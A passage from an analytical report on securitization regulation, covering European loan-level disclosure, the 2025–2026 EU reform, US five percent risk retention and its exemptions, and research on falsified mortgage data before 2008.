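The softened deadline supports part of the prediction, but banks did fill in the forms. They reported about 42 of the 48 mandatory fields on average during the transition, and all 48 by the third quarter of 2013. The objection about accuracy is harder to dismiss. The DataWarehouse checked for overuse of the codes and for values that had changed sharply since the last report, but those checks would miss a false sales figure that a bank repeated every quarter.

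### Whether banks made safer loans

Ertan and colleagues used the new database to test whether disclosure changed lending. They studied 974,717 loans to 606,396 small and medium-sized firms, made by 37 banks in seven euro-area countries between 2009 and 2014 and pooled in 73 deals. Thirteen percent of the loans were made after the lending bank had begun reporting.

The researchers compared these loans with older loans in the same deal. Since one bank usually makes all the loans in such a deal, this removes most differences between banks. They also controlled for the interest rate, collateral, remaining term, industry and any earlier loans between the bank and the borrower.

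| Measure | Average, all loans | Loans made after reporting began | Same test, loans from early 2013 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in default | 7.00% | 2.01 points lower | 0.90 points lower |
| Late payments as a share of the balance | 0.92% | 0.20 points lower | 0.10 points lower |
| Days in arrears | about 5 | 4.2% fewer | 3.0% fewer |
| Expected loss if the borrower defaults | 29.00% | 2.40 points lower | no significant difference |

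A loan made in 2013 had less time to go bad by mid-2014 than one made in 2009, and the European economy was changing too. To account for this, the last column covers only loans from the first two quarters of 2013, which were all about the same age, and compares banks that had begun reporting with banks that began later. The difference in defaults fell by more than half, to 0.90 points, which is probably the safer estimate. The banks that reported early started out weaker, with more bad loans and lower profits than those that began later.

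The ECB may also have watched its borrowers more closely, which could explain the results, but the effects were similar in size when the sample included only the 24 banks that had already borrowed from the ECB before 2013.

#### Better records or more scrutiny

One explanation for the improvement is that the form made banks gather information that helped them choose borrowers. On average, banks filled in 88 of the 113 fields for each loan. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in fields filled was associated with a further 1.0-point drop in the default rate of loans made under the new rule. Specialists at two large banks and staff at the DataWarehouse told the researchers that banks had never collected some of the information before and had kept other items in branch offices or on paper.

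Outside scrutiny may also have played a part. Ertan and colleagues measured it by counting the loans that other banks had reported from the same year, industry and area, since investors and regulators can judge a bank more easily when they have similar loans to compare. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile in this count was associated with a further drop of about 0.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that banks may also have learned from each other's data.

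The evidence on records is only suggestive, because nobody could observe what the banks had collected before 2013, and a bank that fills in many fields may just be well run. If the explanation is right, however, part of the benefit came from compiling the data, whether or not anyone read it. A duty to document training data might likewise improve what developers choose to train on, even if few outsiders read the documentation.

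#### Where the bad loans went

Banks could also have made their deals look better by leaving out weak loans. Klein, Mössinger and Pfingsten (2020) examined the same ECB rule in *Transparency as a remedy for agency problems in securitization?*. They studied 107 pools with more than 2.8 million small-business loans, according to Nagel (2022), the president of Germany's central bank, in *Keynote speech at the 10th anniversary of European DataWarehouse*. Pools under the rule had lower losses, defaults and arrears and were spread over more borrowers and industries. But the University of Münster's summary of the work (2019) adds that the worse loans now tended to stay on the banks' own books.

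That matters to the ECB, which relies on the collateral only if the bank fails to repay. If banks made the collateral safer by putting better existing loans into it, the banks themselves became riskier.

Ertan and colleagues tested whether banks were simply keeping their worst loans out of the pools by looking at the price of insuring a bank's debt against default, which should rise if they were. After 11 banks began to report, the price of one-year insurance fell by 0.47 percentage points and that of five-year insurance by 0.55 points. Compared with similar banks that did not report, only the five-year fall was statistically significant. The results suggest that banks were not simply keeping their worst loans, but the sample is small, and prices may have fallen for other reasons as the euro crisis eased. It is well established that the pools became safer, but less certain that the banks'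 lending as a whole did.

Disclosure also seems to have helped after the sale. Some deals let the bank add new loans to the pool as borrowers repay the old ones, so the bank can add worse loans than the ones they replace. Fenner, Klein and Mössinger (2021) found that loan-level reporting reduced this practice, and that the reporting worked best when the bank also had a reputation to protect.

### Bonds that became harder to sell

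Loan-level data may also have made mortgage bonds less liquid (harder to sell quickly at a fair price). Balakrishnan, Ertan and Lee (2020) tested this in *(When) Does transparency hurt liquidity?* with 1,713 European mortgage-backed tranches, from two years before the ECB's rule to two years after. They compared tranches whose loan data banks had to disclose with tranches the rule did not cover, including others from the same bank at the same time. Their liquidity measure combined an estimate of the gap between buying and selling prices, how prices bounced between trades, and the share of days without a trade.

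Liquidity fell by 0.321, or 23 percent of its standard deviation of 1.397. This is a modest change, which the paper incorrectly describes as a 23 percent decline.

The proposed explanation is again that when some traders can study the loans, others worry about trading with someone who knows more. A hedge fund may have analysts who can work through more than a hundred fields for every mortgage, while an insurer may not. The insurer then has to wonder why the hedge fund wants to sell, so the insurer offers less or stays out of the market.

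Several of the results fit this account:

- The effect was twice as large for tranches with volatile prices, which are harder to value.
- It disappeared where the holders were about equally skilled at analysing loans.
- The very safest tranches, which almost never lose money, were no less liquid than before.
- The first-loss tranches, whose buyers always had to study the loans, became easier to trade.

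Research on American car-loan bonds suggested that disclosure made even AAA tranches less useful as collateral, so the two markets seem to differ in how senior the affected tranches are. In both, disclosure mainly harms holders who would rather not analyse the loans, including large ones such as bank and insurance company treasuries.

### From the ECB's condition to EU law

The EU's Securitisation Regulation requires loan-level reporting even from issuers that never borrow from the ECB. It was adopted in 2017 and has applied to deals since January 2019. It has separate templates for home mortgages, commercial property loans, company loans, car loans, consumer loans, credit cards and leases, and another for assets that fit none of these. Issuers also file a regular investor report and notices of significant events.

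European DataWarehouse's *Gap Analysis 3.0* (2019) explains that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU markets supervisor, based its draft of the EU templates on the ECB's own. The European Commission asked ESMA in a December 2018 letter to consider allowing "no data" codes in more fields. The ECB moved to the EU templates on 1 October 2021. It still requires every completed template to be submitted to a registered database, but its *Loan-level requirements* no longer sets a minimum data score.

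The regulation treats a deal as private if the law does not require a prospectus for it. Issuers of private deals must still disclose loan data to their investors and supervisors, using the same templates, but they need not send it to a repository (a database registered with ESMA), so outsiders do not see it. Unlike an American issuer using Rule 144A, a European issuer therefore cannot avoid loan-level disclosure by selling privately.

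European banks, insurers, pension funds and fund managers must also verify that the seller has supplied the required data and kept its share of the risk, and they must analyse the deal's risks before they buy. Issuers outside the EU therefore have to satisfy these checks too if they want European buyers. Because buyers are legally responsible for a missing template, some may check that it exists without studying what is in it.

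### What the templates cost and who reads them

Issuers and many policymakers argue that the reporting costs too much for what it achieves. The European Parliament's economic committee called the templates for both public and private deals too costly and burdensome, according to the Parliament's summary of the committee's report (2026). European securitization has not returned to its pre-crisis size, which issuers blame partly on the reporting rules and partly on the capital that banks and insurers must hold against these bonds. But the slump began ten years before the regulation applied, so the reporting rules cannot have caused it.

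There is little evidence about who reads the loan-level data. In June 2014 the DataWarehouse had more than 160 institutional subscribers for 719 deals, and its staff told Balakrishnan and colleagues that only some institutional investors used the data. Many European deals had few outside readers because the bank that made the loans also held the bonds. The American car-loan files seem to have drawn more readers, perhaps because they are openly accessible.

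Supervisors are among the heaviest users. Joachim Nagel said that Bundesbank staff rely on the data to monitor German deals and vet new ones that the euro-area central banks might buy. He said "there can be no due diligence without transparency." At the time of his speech, the database held more than 94 million loans and other assets from over 1,600 pools in 16 countries. Nagel was speaking at the DataWarehouse's own anniversary, and the central banks had created the demand for it, but the use he described was routine. Researchers also could not have studied the rule's effects without the database.

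The two sides partly have different readers in mind. A database that few investors open can still be worth keeping for supervisors, but supervisors may need fewer fields. Issuers can then fairly complain about preparing documents for buyers who do not read them.

### The reform of 2025 and 2026

On 17 June 2025 the European Commission proposed a lighter regime as part of a wider plan to revive securitization. Its main changes to disclosure, according to the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2017/2402 for securitisation and creating a specific framework*, were these:

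- The templates would lose at least 35 percent of their required fields.
- Issuers would no longer report individual loans in pools of many small, short-term debts, such as credit card balances.
- Private deals would have a much shorter template, designed only for supervisors.
- Investors would no longer have to verify certain facts if the seller was based and supervised in the EU.

The exemption for credit cards would bring the EU closer to the American rule, which doesn't require loan-level data on them. Card balances are small and soon repaid, so investors learn less from data on individual loans.

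The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its position in December 2025, and the Parliament's committee tabled its report in May 2026. The committee kept the 35 percent target but wanted any deal whose pool the originator or sponsor actively managed to count as public and use the fuller template, even if it had no prospectus. It also wanted the European Banking Authority to decide which kinds of loans issuers could report in aggregate. According to European DataWarehouse's *EU Securitisation Reform*, the Parliament favoured sending private deals through the existing repositories too. Supervisors could then see public and private deals in one place, though buyers of private deals would get less data from the template.

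The Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 21 October 2026. Neither had released the details by early December, according to *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum* (Hintze, 2026). Lawyers expect at least 35 percent fewer mandatory fields and more aggregated reporting for pools of many small debts. By these accounts, the agreement keeps the templates, loan-level data for larger and longer loans, and, in reduced form, buyers' duty to investigate. David Bergman, who heads structured finance at the rating agency Scope Ratings, is unsure how much simpler issuers' work will become.

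The technical details of the text must still be finalized, and both institutions must formally approve it before it is published in the EU's Official Journal and takes effect (EUbusiness, *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market*, 2026). Bergman expects this in the second quarter of 2027. New technical standards must then set out the shorter templates, so issuers may keep using the current ones for some time.

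How much changes in practice also depends on the ECB, which has applied its collateral rules to every securitized bond that a bank wants to pledge, regardless of any exemption under EU law. If it continues to require loan-level data for bonds backed by credit card debt, banks that want to borrow against them will still have to supply it.

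## Risk retention: the five percent rule and its exemptions

A sponsor that sells every bond earns its fee whether or not the borrowers repay. Publishing loan data did not lead American car lenders to make noticeably safer loans. Risk retention makes the sponsor lose money too when the loans go bad. It depends on losses that can be counted in dollars, and it is unclear whether AI has an equivalent.

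Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Credit risk retention*, requires a sponsor to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk of the loans it securitizes and bars it from hedging that share or passing it on. Congress gave regulators 270 days to write the details. Six agencies published their joint rule in the Federal Register (2014) on 24 December 2014, more than three years late. The rule has applied to home-mortgage deals since December 2015 and to other types since December 2016. Unlike the loan-data rule, it also covers private sales under Rule 144A.

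### What the sponsor has to keep

The current text, in eCFR's *Credit Risk Retention*, lets the sponsor choose among three forms:

- A vertical stake is at least 5 percent of every tranche, from the safest to the riskiest.
- A horizontal stake is the first-loss tranche, or several of the lowest tranches, with a fair value of at least 5 percent of all the bonds in the deal.
- A combined stake mixes the two in percentages that add up to at least 5, such as 3 percent vertical and 2 percent horizontal.

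These forms cost about the same to hold but expose the sponsor to very different losses. Suppose a sponsor securitizes a $500 million pool and keeps a $25 million stake, and that every bond is worth its face value.

| Pool losses | Vertical holder loses | First-loss holder loses |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.25 million | $5 million |
| $15 million | $0.75 million | $15 million |
| $25 million | $1.25 million | $25 million |
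| $50 million | $2.5 million | $25 million |

When the pool loses $15 million, the vertical holder loses 3 percent of its stake and the first-loss holder loses 60 percent. A sponsor with the 3-and-2 combination would lose a little over $10 million. The vertical holder bears five cents of every dollar lost, while the first-loss holder bears every dollar until its stake is gone and nothing afterwards. The first-loss holder therefore has a strong reason to avoid ordinary losses but little reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 million or $100 million.

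New Century's 2006 deal shows how little a sponsor can lose under the vertical form. A 5 percent vertical stake in that $881 million pool would have been about $44 million, including $35 million in AAA bonds. At the projected loss of 8.58 percent, the vertical stake would have lost $3.8 million, while a first-loss stake of the same size would have lost the whole $44 million.

First-loss tranches sell for much less than face value, so a sponsor has to hold a larger face amount to reach 5 percent. The sponsor also values the stake itself, and if it assumes few defaults, the stake looks more valuable and it can hold less. The rule therefore requires the sponsor to disclose before the sale its valuation method and its assumptions about defaults, recoveries and discount rates.

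#### Hedging, selling and the end of the duty

A sponsor could get around the rule by keeping the stake and buying insurance against losses on it. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a sponsor therefore may not sell the stake, except to a company in which it has a majority interest, or buy a derivative that pays out if the deal's own bonds or loans go bad. It may hedge against changes in interest rates and exchange rates, and it may trade on an index of securitized bonds if its own deals make up only a small part of the index.

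For most deals, the bans end once two years have passed and both the loans and the bonds have shrunk to 33 percent of their original balance. For home mortgages, they end once five years have passed and the loans have shrunk to 25 percent of their original balance, or after seven years at the latest.

In commercial mortgage deals, the rule lets one or two specialist investors, known as B-piece buyers, hold the horizontal stake in the sponsor's place. These investors had long bought the first-loss tranches of such deals. They must pay in cash, without borrowing from the sponsor or most other parties to the deal, and review every loan before the sale. They must hold the stake for five years, after which they can sell it only to a buyer that accepts similar limits. The sponsor must monitor them. An independent adviser watches the firm that handles troubled loans, because that firm may belong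 to the B-piece buyer.

### The exemption for qualified mortgages

Congress exempted deals that consist entirely of "qualified residential mortgages". It told the regulators to define these by features that past data had linked to fewer defaults, and suggested proof of income, limits on debt relative to income, and mortgage insurance. It also barred them from making the definition broader than that of the "qualified mortgage", a standard in consumer protection law for loans that borrowers can be expected to repay.

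The regulators made the definition of a qualified residential mortgage as broad as the law allowed, identical to that of a qualified mortgage. They explained why in a later review, *Credit Risk Retention* (Federal Register, 2021). The features of a qualified mortgage did predict fewer defaults, as Congress had asked, and the regulators feared that a narrower definition would make mortgages harder to get when lenders were already cautious.

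The two standards have different purposes, however. The consumer standard concerns whether a borrower can afford the payments, while a bondholder also wants to know what happens if the borrower stops paying. A borrower with a steady income may owe nearly the full value of the house, and if house prices fall and the borrower defaults, the lender loses money. The regulators confirmed in 2021 that the loan's size relative to the house's value and the borrower's credit score both predict default. They still left both out of the exemption's criteria, as they had after considering them in 2014.

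The review found that mortgages on which debt payments took more than 43 percent of the borrower's income were more likely to be 90 days late within four years. That supported the definition in force during the review period. But in December 2020 the consumer regulator replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on the loan's price. The exemption changed too, because the retention rule refers to the consumer standard "as amended from time to time". The regulators expected little effect on the mortgage market, but an agency whose task is to protect borrowers now decides which bonds are safe enough to be exempt from retention.

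If one loan fails the standard, the sponsor must retain 5 percent of the credit risk of the whole pool. If the sponsor discovers such a loan only after the sale, it can keep the exemption by buying the loan back within 90 days.

The exemption split the private market. Deals made up of large loans to borrowers with strong credit are mostly exempt, while deals made up of loans that don't meet the exemption's standard are subject to the retention requirement. The market for these non-exempt deals was competitive through the end of 2019, and regulators concluded that the requirement had not kept issuers from raising money.

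Between 2015 and 2020, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and government insurance programmes bought or insured 62 to 76 percent of new first mortgages by value each year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee their bonds in full, and the five percent rule counts this guarantee as retention for as long as the government controls and supports them. Home mortgages were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, yet the rule now covers only a small part of that market. Its defence is that it still applies to loans outside the qualified mortgage standard, which include the riskier kinds.

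Regulators made the exemption for commercial mortgages much narrower, limiting the size of the loan relative to the property's value and requiring minimum levels of rental income. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) estimated that about 4 percent of the privately securitized commercial mortgages in a large sample would qualify. The Philadelphia Fed (2018) therefore described the rule as binding for commercial mortgages but not for most home mortgages.

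### The court ruling on loan funds

A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is a fund that buys pieces of large loans to heavily indebted companies and pays for them by selling bonds in tranches. An "open-market" CLO buys its loans from unrelated sellers. At the time of the ruling, the market was worth about $500 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (2018). The SEC and the Federal Reserve treated the managers of these funds as sponsors, so each had to buy 5 percent of its own fund, and the managers' trade association sued.

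A federal appeals court ruled for the managers on 9 February 2018. In *Loan Syndications & Trading Ass'n v. SEC. & Exch. Comm'n*, Judge Williams (2018) based the decision on two verbs in the statute, which requires a firm that "transfers" loans to "retain" some of their risk. A CLO manager never owns the loans. The fund raises money from investors and then buys loans in the market on the manager's advice. The manager therefore has no transferred loans whose risk it could retain, and the rule forced it to buy risk it had never held.

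The agencies argued that a manager transfers loans "indirectly" by causing the fund to buy them. The court replied that under this reading, brokers and lawyers would also be transferring loans, since they too help arrange sales. The word "indirectly" was meant to cover a firm that transfers its own loans through subsidiaries.

The agencies also warned that a bank could avoid the rule by hiring an outside manager to choose loans the bank had already approved, so that nobody would count as the sponsor. Williams answered that the duty would still apply to the bank, because it would be transferring its own loans through an agent. If a gap remained, Congress had created it, and regulators could not close it by stretching the statute's words.

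The opinion added that CLO managers were a poor target. Their pay depends on how the loans perform, and a typical fund holds only 100 to 250 loans to companies about which much is known. Only six CLOs defaulted during the crisis, and all recovered, while 435 funds built from other securitized bonds defaulted. This is a fair reply to the claim that managers have no stake, but a manager that loses only future fees is better off than one that also loses its own capital.

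The agencies did not appeal further. A lower court entered the final order on 5 April 2018, according to Sidley (2018), the law firm that represented the managers. The duty had applied to CLO managers for about 15 months. One forecast was that the duty would shrink the market by 60 to 90 percent, but the Congressional Research Service notes that CLO volume rose significantly in 2017. CLOs made from a lender's own loans still have to meet the rule.

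### Safer commercial mortgages at a disputed price

Because most home mortgages and CLOs were outside the rule, commercial mortgages offered the best test of it. Furfine studied 62,155 loans in deals completed between January 2014 and March 2018. About 12,800 were in private deals, which became subject to the rule in December 2016. The rest served as the comparison group because they were in deals guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar bodies, where the rule changed nothing.

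A lender in 2016 could not be sure whether it would sell a new loan before or after the deadline, so Furfine estimated each loan's chance of falling under the rule from how long similar loans had taken to sell in 2015. For a private loan made on 15 September 2016, 100 days before the deadline, that chance was about 22 percent.

The estimated effects on private loans, relative to the comparison group, were these:

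- Loans were smaller relative to the property's value, by 3.6 percentage points.
- The property's income covered the loan payments by a wider margin, equal to 26 percent of the payments.
- Interest rates were 0.47 percentage points higher, which comes to $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

By June 2018, loans under the rule were also nearly 5 percentage points less likely to be in trouble than their visible features would predict. That suggests lenders had checked them more carefully in ways the data does not show. The evidence is early, however, because only 4.6 percent of all the loans had any sign of trouble, and about four-fifths of those were on a watchlist but still up to date on payments. The published version, Furfine (2020), keeps the same conclusions.

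Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, used the same kind of comparison on 63,153 loans securitized between 2010 and 2019. They also found that loans became safer, with smaller loans relative to property values and better coverage of payments, but they found significantly lower interest rates rather than higher ones.

Either result is possible in theory. A sponsor that must tie up money in a stake will try to recover the cost by charging borrowers higher rates. But safer loans justify lower rates, and investors may accept less interest when the sponsor or a B-piece buyer shares their losses. The results may also differ because Furfine observed only the first 15 months under the rule, when sponsors were still adapting, while the later study includes nearly three years.

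The estimated effect on price also depends heavily on method. In Furfine's data, the raw gap between the two groups widened by only 0.15 percentage points. The estimate grew to 0.27 after controlling for market interest rates, to 0.37 after controlling for the lender, the property and the month, and to 0.47 after controlling for lenders' uncertainty about the deadline. It is reasonable to believe that the rule made commercial loans safer, but how much it cost borrowers remains uncertain.

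Regulation AB may also have improved the loans, and the rating agency Fitch gave it more credit than risk retention (Commercial Observer, 2017). Fitch said the regulation had halved the number of lenders supplying loans to these deals, so a borrower who disliked one lender's terms could no longer easily find another. Because the regulation affected private deals but not government-backed ones, comparing the two groups cannot fully separate its effect from that of retention. But Fitch dated the change to about 2015, which would not by itself explain a break at the end of 2016.

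The comparison group is also not ideal, because apartment buildings secured 87 percent of the government-backed loans but only about a fifth of the private ones, which also financed offices, shops and hotels. Furfine repeated the analysis for apartment buildings alone and found similar effects on rates and loan sizes.

#### Rushing the deadline and holding the minimum

Sponsors clearly wanted to avoid the duty. In the first half of 2016, the median private loan took 3.5 months to reach a bond deal. In the six months before the deadline, this fell to just over two months, while government-backed loans showed no similar drop. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) reports that loans took longer to securitize under the rule and that banks' lending grew more slowly. It also found fewer defaults and less "rating shopping", which means asking several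 agencies for ratings and using the most generous one.

The rule also made first-loss stakes much larger. In 234 deals from 2004 to 2007, B-piece buyers held 3.4 percent of face value on average. In the 24 deals after 2016 that used the horizontal form, they held 10.3 percent, because these tranches sold for about half their face value. Nearly all the new stakes were between 10.0 and 10.6 percent, just enough to comply.

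Before the crisis, the size of the B-piece varied with the riskiness of the loans, so investors could learn something about that risk from it. Under the rule, the size is much the same in every deal. Several economic models predict that a flat minimum will have this drawback, because a sponsor with good loans can no longer stand out by keeping a stake that others would not. Sponsors could still keep more than 5 percent, but hardly any did.

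### European home loans after the sale

A sponsor's incentives also matter after the sale, because the bank that made the loans often keeps collecting the payments. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) uses the European DataWarehouse's files to follow 2.4 million home loans in 156 deals issued between 2009 and 2017. It compares loans from the same bank at the same time, some in deals where the bank had kept at least 5 percent and others in deals where it had not.

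Banks looked after the first group better and were about three times as likely to update a borrower's credit rating or revalue the house. The loans were 58 percent less likely to stop performing, and those that did fall behind spent 12 fewer months in arrears. Losses were about €112 lower per loan per year, or €1.75 million a year for the average deal.

The main doubt is whether banks had put better loans into the deals where they kept a stake. Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign of this in the loans' recorded features, and two further statistical methods supported their result. But banks were not randomly assigned to keep a stake. Most deals without retention were issued before the EU's 5 percent rule took effect in January 2011. After that, a bank could still issue one if it sold the bonds only to investors outside the EU, because the rule worked by barring EU investors from buying them.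 Banks that gave up EU buyers to avoid keeping a 5 percent stake may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Some European banks kept whole deals to pledge to the ECB, so a bank might have held all the risk of a deal whose prospectus promised no retention. Such cases would tend to make the effect of retention look smaller than it was.

### Whether banks moved the risk elsewhere

Keeping a stake in one pool of loans may make a bank more careful with that pool but less careful with everything else. *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk* (Cheng 2023), a Bank of Canada working paper, explains how this could happen. Bank shareholders keep the gains from risky bets while the bank's lenders bear part of the losses, which tempts the bank to take more risk. Selling loans weakens that temptation if buyers pay more for good ones, and keeping loans restores it.

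In an invented example, a bank uses $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money to make $100 of loans. Safe loans return $106. Risky loans return either $124 or $76 with equal probability, for an average of $100.

- If the bank sells all the loans to buyers who can tell the two kinds apart, it receives $106 for the safe loans and $100 for the risky ones. After it repays the $90, the safe loans leave it with $16 and the risky ones with $10.
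- If the bank keeps all the loans, the safe ones still leave $16. The risky ones leave $34 half the time and nothing the other half, or $17 on average, because the lenders absorb the rest of the loss. The bank's shareholders now prefer the worse loans.

In Cheng's model, the bank also chooses how closely to monitor the loans it has made. More retention always encourages monitoring, but beyond some level it also encourages gambling. Monitoring and gambling should therefore rise together only when the required stake is too high.

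Cheng tested this using the American rule, which reached home-mortgage deals a year before other deals. Compared with other banks, banks that securitized home mortgages increased their risk-weighted assets (a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily) by 2 percentage points of total assets. The share of their loans that were overdue fell by 0.3 points. Cheng reads this as banks both gambling more and monitoring their loans more, and concludes that 5 percent is too much.

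The paper's conclusion depends on its model. In the invented example, shareholders would switch to risky loans only if the bank kept more than 90 percent of them, so the harmful level of retention could be far above 5 percent. The large effect in home mortgages is also odd, because most deals in that market were exempt. Some of the rise in risk-weighted assets may reflect the retained bonds themselves, since regulators treat the lowest tranches as very risky. The paper is better evidence that retention can have side effects than that 5 percent is the wrong level.

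Paul Willen, an economist whom Furfine cites, makes a related objection. He argues that financial firms already held too much property risk, which made the crisis worse, and that forcing them to hold more would have made it worse still.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The commercial mortgage studies covered new loans, the European study covered how banks treated loans after selling them, and Cheng examined a bank's entire balance sheet. A bank's loan pools can be safer even as the bank itself is riskier. Klein and colleagues found something similar under the ECB's data rule, where the worse loans tended to stay on the banks' own books. The only direct contradiction concerns the interest rates on commercial mortgages.

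### Meeting the rule at the lowest cost

Sponsors can reduce the cost of the stake in several ways, some of which weaken the rule more than others. The simplest is to choose the form that suits them. Of the 63 private commercial mortgage deals in Furfine's sample that came under the rule, 23 used the vertical form, 24 the horizontal and 16 a combination.

In most horizontal deals the sponsor kept nothing, because a B-piece buyer took the stake. The rule can still serve its purpose, because the buyer can refuse a deal or demand that the sponsor remove a weak loan. Such demands had become rare before the crisis, when a buyer could resell its tranche immediately. A buyer that must hold the tranche for five years has more reason to be strict.

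Furfine found no consistent difference in loan quality between the three forms across the full sample. This is surprising, since a vertical holder bears only five cents of each dollar lost. Perhaps even a small stake makes sponsors more careful, or part of the improvement had another cause. The sample of 63 deals may also have been too small to show a real difference.

A sponsor can pass part of the stake to a firm that originated loans in the pool. The originator must take at least 20 percent of the stake, and its percentage of the stake cannot exceed the percentage of the pool it originated. This saves the sponsor money and may improve incentives, because the originator knows the borrowers best.

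Borrowing against the stake is more worrying. Suppose the sponsor in the earlier example keeps a $25 million first-loss stake and borrows $20 million against it, so only $5 million of its own money is tied up. The pool then loses $15 million, which leaves the stake worth $10 million. If the lender could claim only the stake, the sponsor would hand it over and lose $5 million, and the lender would lose the other $10 million.

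eCFR prevents this by requiring "full recourse", which means that the lender can also claim the borrower's other assets. The sponsor must then find the missing $10 million and loses $15 million in total, exactly as if it had not borrowed. Borrowing of this kind lowers the cost of holding the stake without reducing the risk.

The protection is weaker when a subsidiary holds the stake. As the rule is worded, the loan then needs full recourse only to the subsidiary, which may own little else, so the sponsor's loss would again stop at the $5 million it had put in. Since the sponsor needs only a majority interest in the subsidiary, outside investors could supply almost half of that, cutting the sponsor's own loss to just over $2.5 million. It is unclear how many sponsors go this far. New Century's promises to buy back bad loans had the same weakness, because they too depended on a company that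 might be unable to pay.

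## Falsified loan data: the Tricolor case and the duty to check

An issuer can fill in every field of a standard loan file correctly formatted and still mislead investors by misstating what a borrower owes. Mortgage sellers did this on a large scale before 2008, and American lawmakers responded with several checks, most of which cover only registered deals. Tricolor, a subprime car lender that collapsed in September 2025, sold its bonds without registering them. Three of its former executives have pleaded guilty to fraud.

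### What outside records revealed about pre-crisis mortgages

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked what sellers told investors against records the sellers did not control, a credit bureau's data on the same borrowers. In 7 to 14 percent of loans, the sellers had given false information about the borrower's equity, which is the house's value minus the debt on it. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar ones, and they appeared in bonds sold by every reputable firm.

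A hidden second mortgage is the typical case. Suppose a buyer pays $200,000 for a house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and, on the same day, a second of $40,000. If the file omits the second mortgage, the borrower appears to have 20 percent equity but has none. Even careful analysis of the file would not reveal this to an investor, because the second mortgage is not in the data.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for three kinds of misreporting. They found at least one in about 48 percent of loans, and these loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (Strauss, 2016), a digest of the study for investment professionals, reports that the researchers matched 3,143,755 first mortgages made between 2002 and 2007 with house and county records.

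| Misreporting | How the researchers detected it | How common | Increase in likelihood of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mortgage left out | County records showed another loan on the house from the same day | 13.4% of loans reported as having none | 97% |
| Owner falsely said to live in the house | The county sent the tax bill to a different, non-business address | 7.7% of loans reported as owner-occupied | 8% |
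| Inflated appraisal | The stated value exceeded a computer model's estimate | 44.9% of loans | 34% |

Inflated appraisals make up most of the 48 percent and are the weakest evidence. The researchers generally counted an appraisal as inflated if it was 5 percent above the model's estimate, and a model can easily miss by that much on a single house. They used a stricter 20 percent threshold when testing the link with defaults. A second mortgage in the county register is much harder to dispute. But the researchers did not look for false incomes, so they missed some misreporting.

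Loans with full paperwork had about as much misreporting as loans with little. Requiring more documents evidently did not make the data more accurate.

The studies disagree about who was responsible. Piskorski and colleagues concluded that the false information probably entered after the originator had made the loan. But Griffin and Maturana found that in two-thirds of the cases with a hidden second mortgage, the same originator had made both loans, so it must have known. *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages* (Yavas and Zhu, 2024) found that lenders also failed to report more than 40 percent of the second mortgages on loans they kept. A lender has little reason to deceive itself about its own loans, so some of the errors probably came from poor records rather than fraud.

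Underwriters, the banks that sell new bonds to investors, hired firms to check the loans, but Strauss reports that these firms typically reviewed only 3 to 10 percent of a pool, and that 28 percent of the loans in one sample fell short of the required standards. Suppose a firm checks 50 loans out of 1,000 and rejects 14, or 28 percent. If the bank removes all 14 and the sample was random, about 266 bad loans remain among the 950 that nobody checked. In practice, banks replaced only some of the rejected loans.

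It is less clear that false data helped cause the crisis. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a reply to an early version of the Piskorski paper, argued that any deception had little or no effect on what investors bought. That argument is compatible with the studies' findings, since buyers who never studied the loans would have bought the bonds anyway. Accuracy matters more now that the rules expect buyers to use the data.

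### The checks added after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act and Regulation AB II introduced five checks on loan data:

| Check | Who carries it out | Registered deals | Unregistered deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the pool before the sale | The issuer, or a firm it hires | All | None |
| Certification of the prospectus | A chief executive on the issuer's side | Shelf offerings only | None |
| Review of late loans for broken promises | An independent reviewer | Shelf offerings only | None |
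| Public reports of demands to buy back loans | The sponsor | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of outside due diligence findings | The issuer or underwriter | If rated | If rated |

A shelf offering lets an issuer register once and then quickly sell a series of deals to the public. The certification and the independent reviewer are among the conditions that replaced the old requirement of high credit ratings.

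The issuer's review must give reasonable assurance that the prospectus describes the loans accurately in all material respects. The issuer may check a sample rather than every loan, and it must disclose what it did and found. The chief executive of the company that transfers the loans to the trust certifies that, to the executive's knowledge, the prospectus contains no material falsehood, and that there is a reasonable basis to expect the loans to bring in enough cash to pay the bonds.

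The independent reviewer cannot be affiliated with the sponsor, the servicer or the trustee. It starts work only if late payments in the pool pass a level set in the contract and investors then vote for a review. It tests loans that are at least 60 days late against the promises made about them. Investors can use its report to demand that the responsible firm buy loans back.

The other two checks apply to private sales as well. Sponsors must report how many loans they were asked to buy back and what happened to each demand. An issuer or underwriter doesn't have to hire an outside firm to check the loans behind rated bonds, but if it does, it must publish the firm's findings at least five business days before the first sale.

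None of these rules requires anyone to compare the loans with an outside record, such as a land register or a state's vehicle titles. A diligent reviewer may do so, but checking the issuer's data against the issuer's own files is enough to satisfy the rules.

### The alleged fraud at Tricolor

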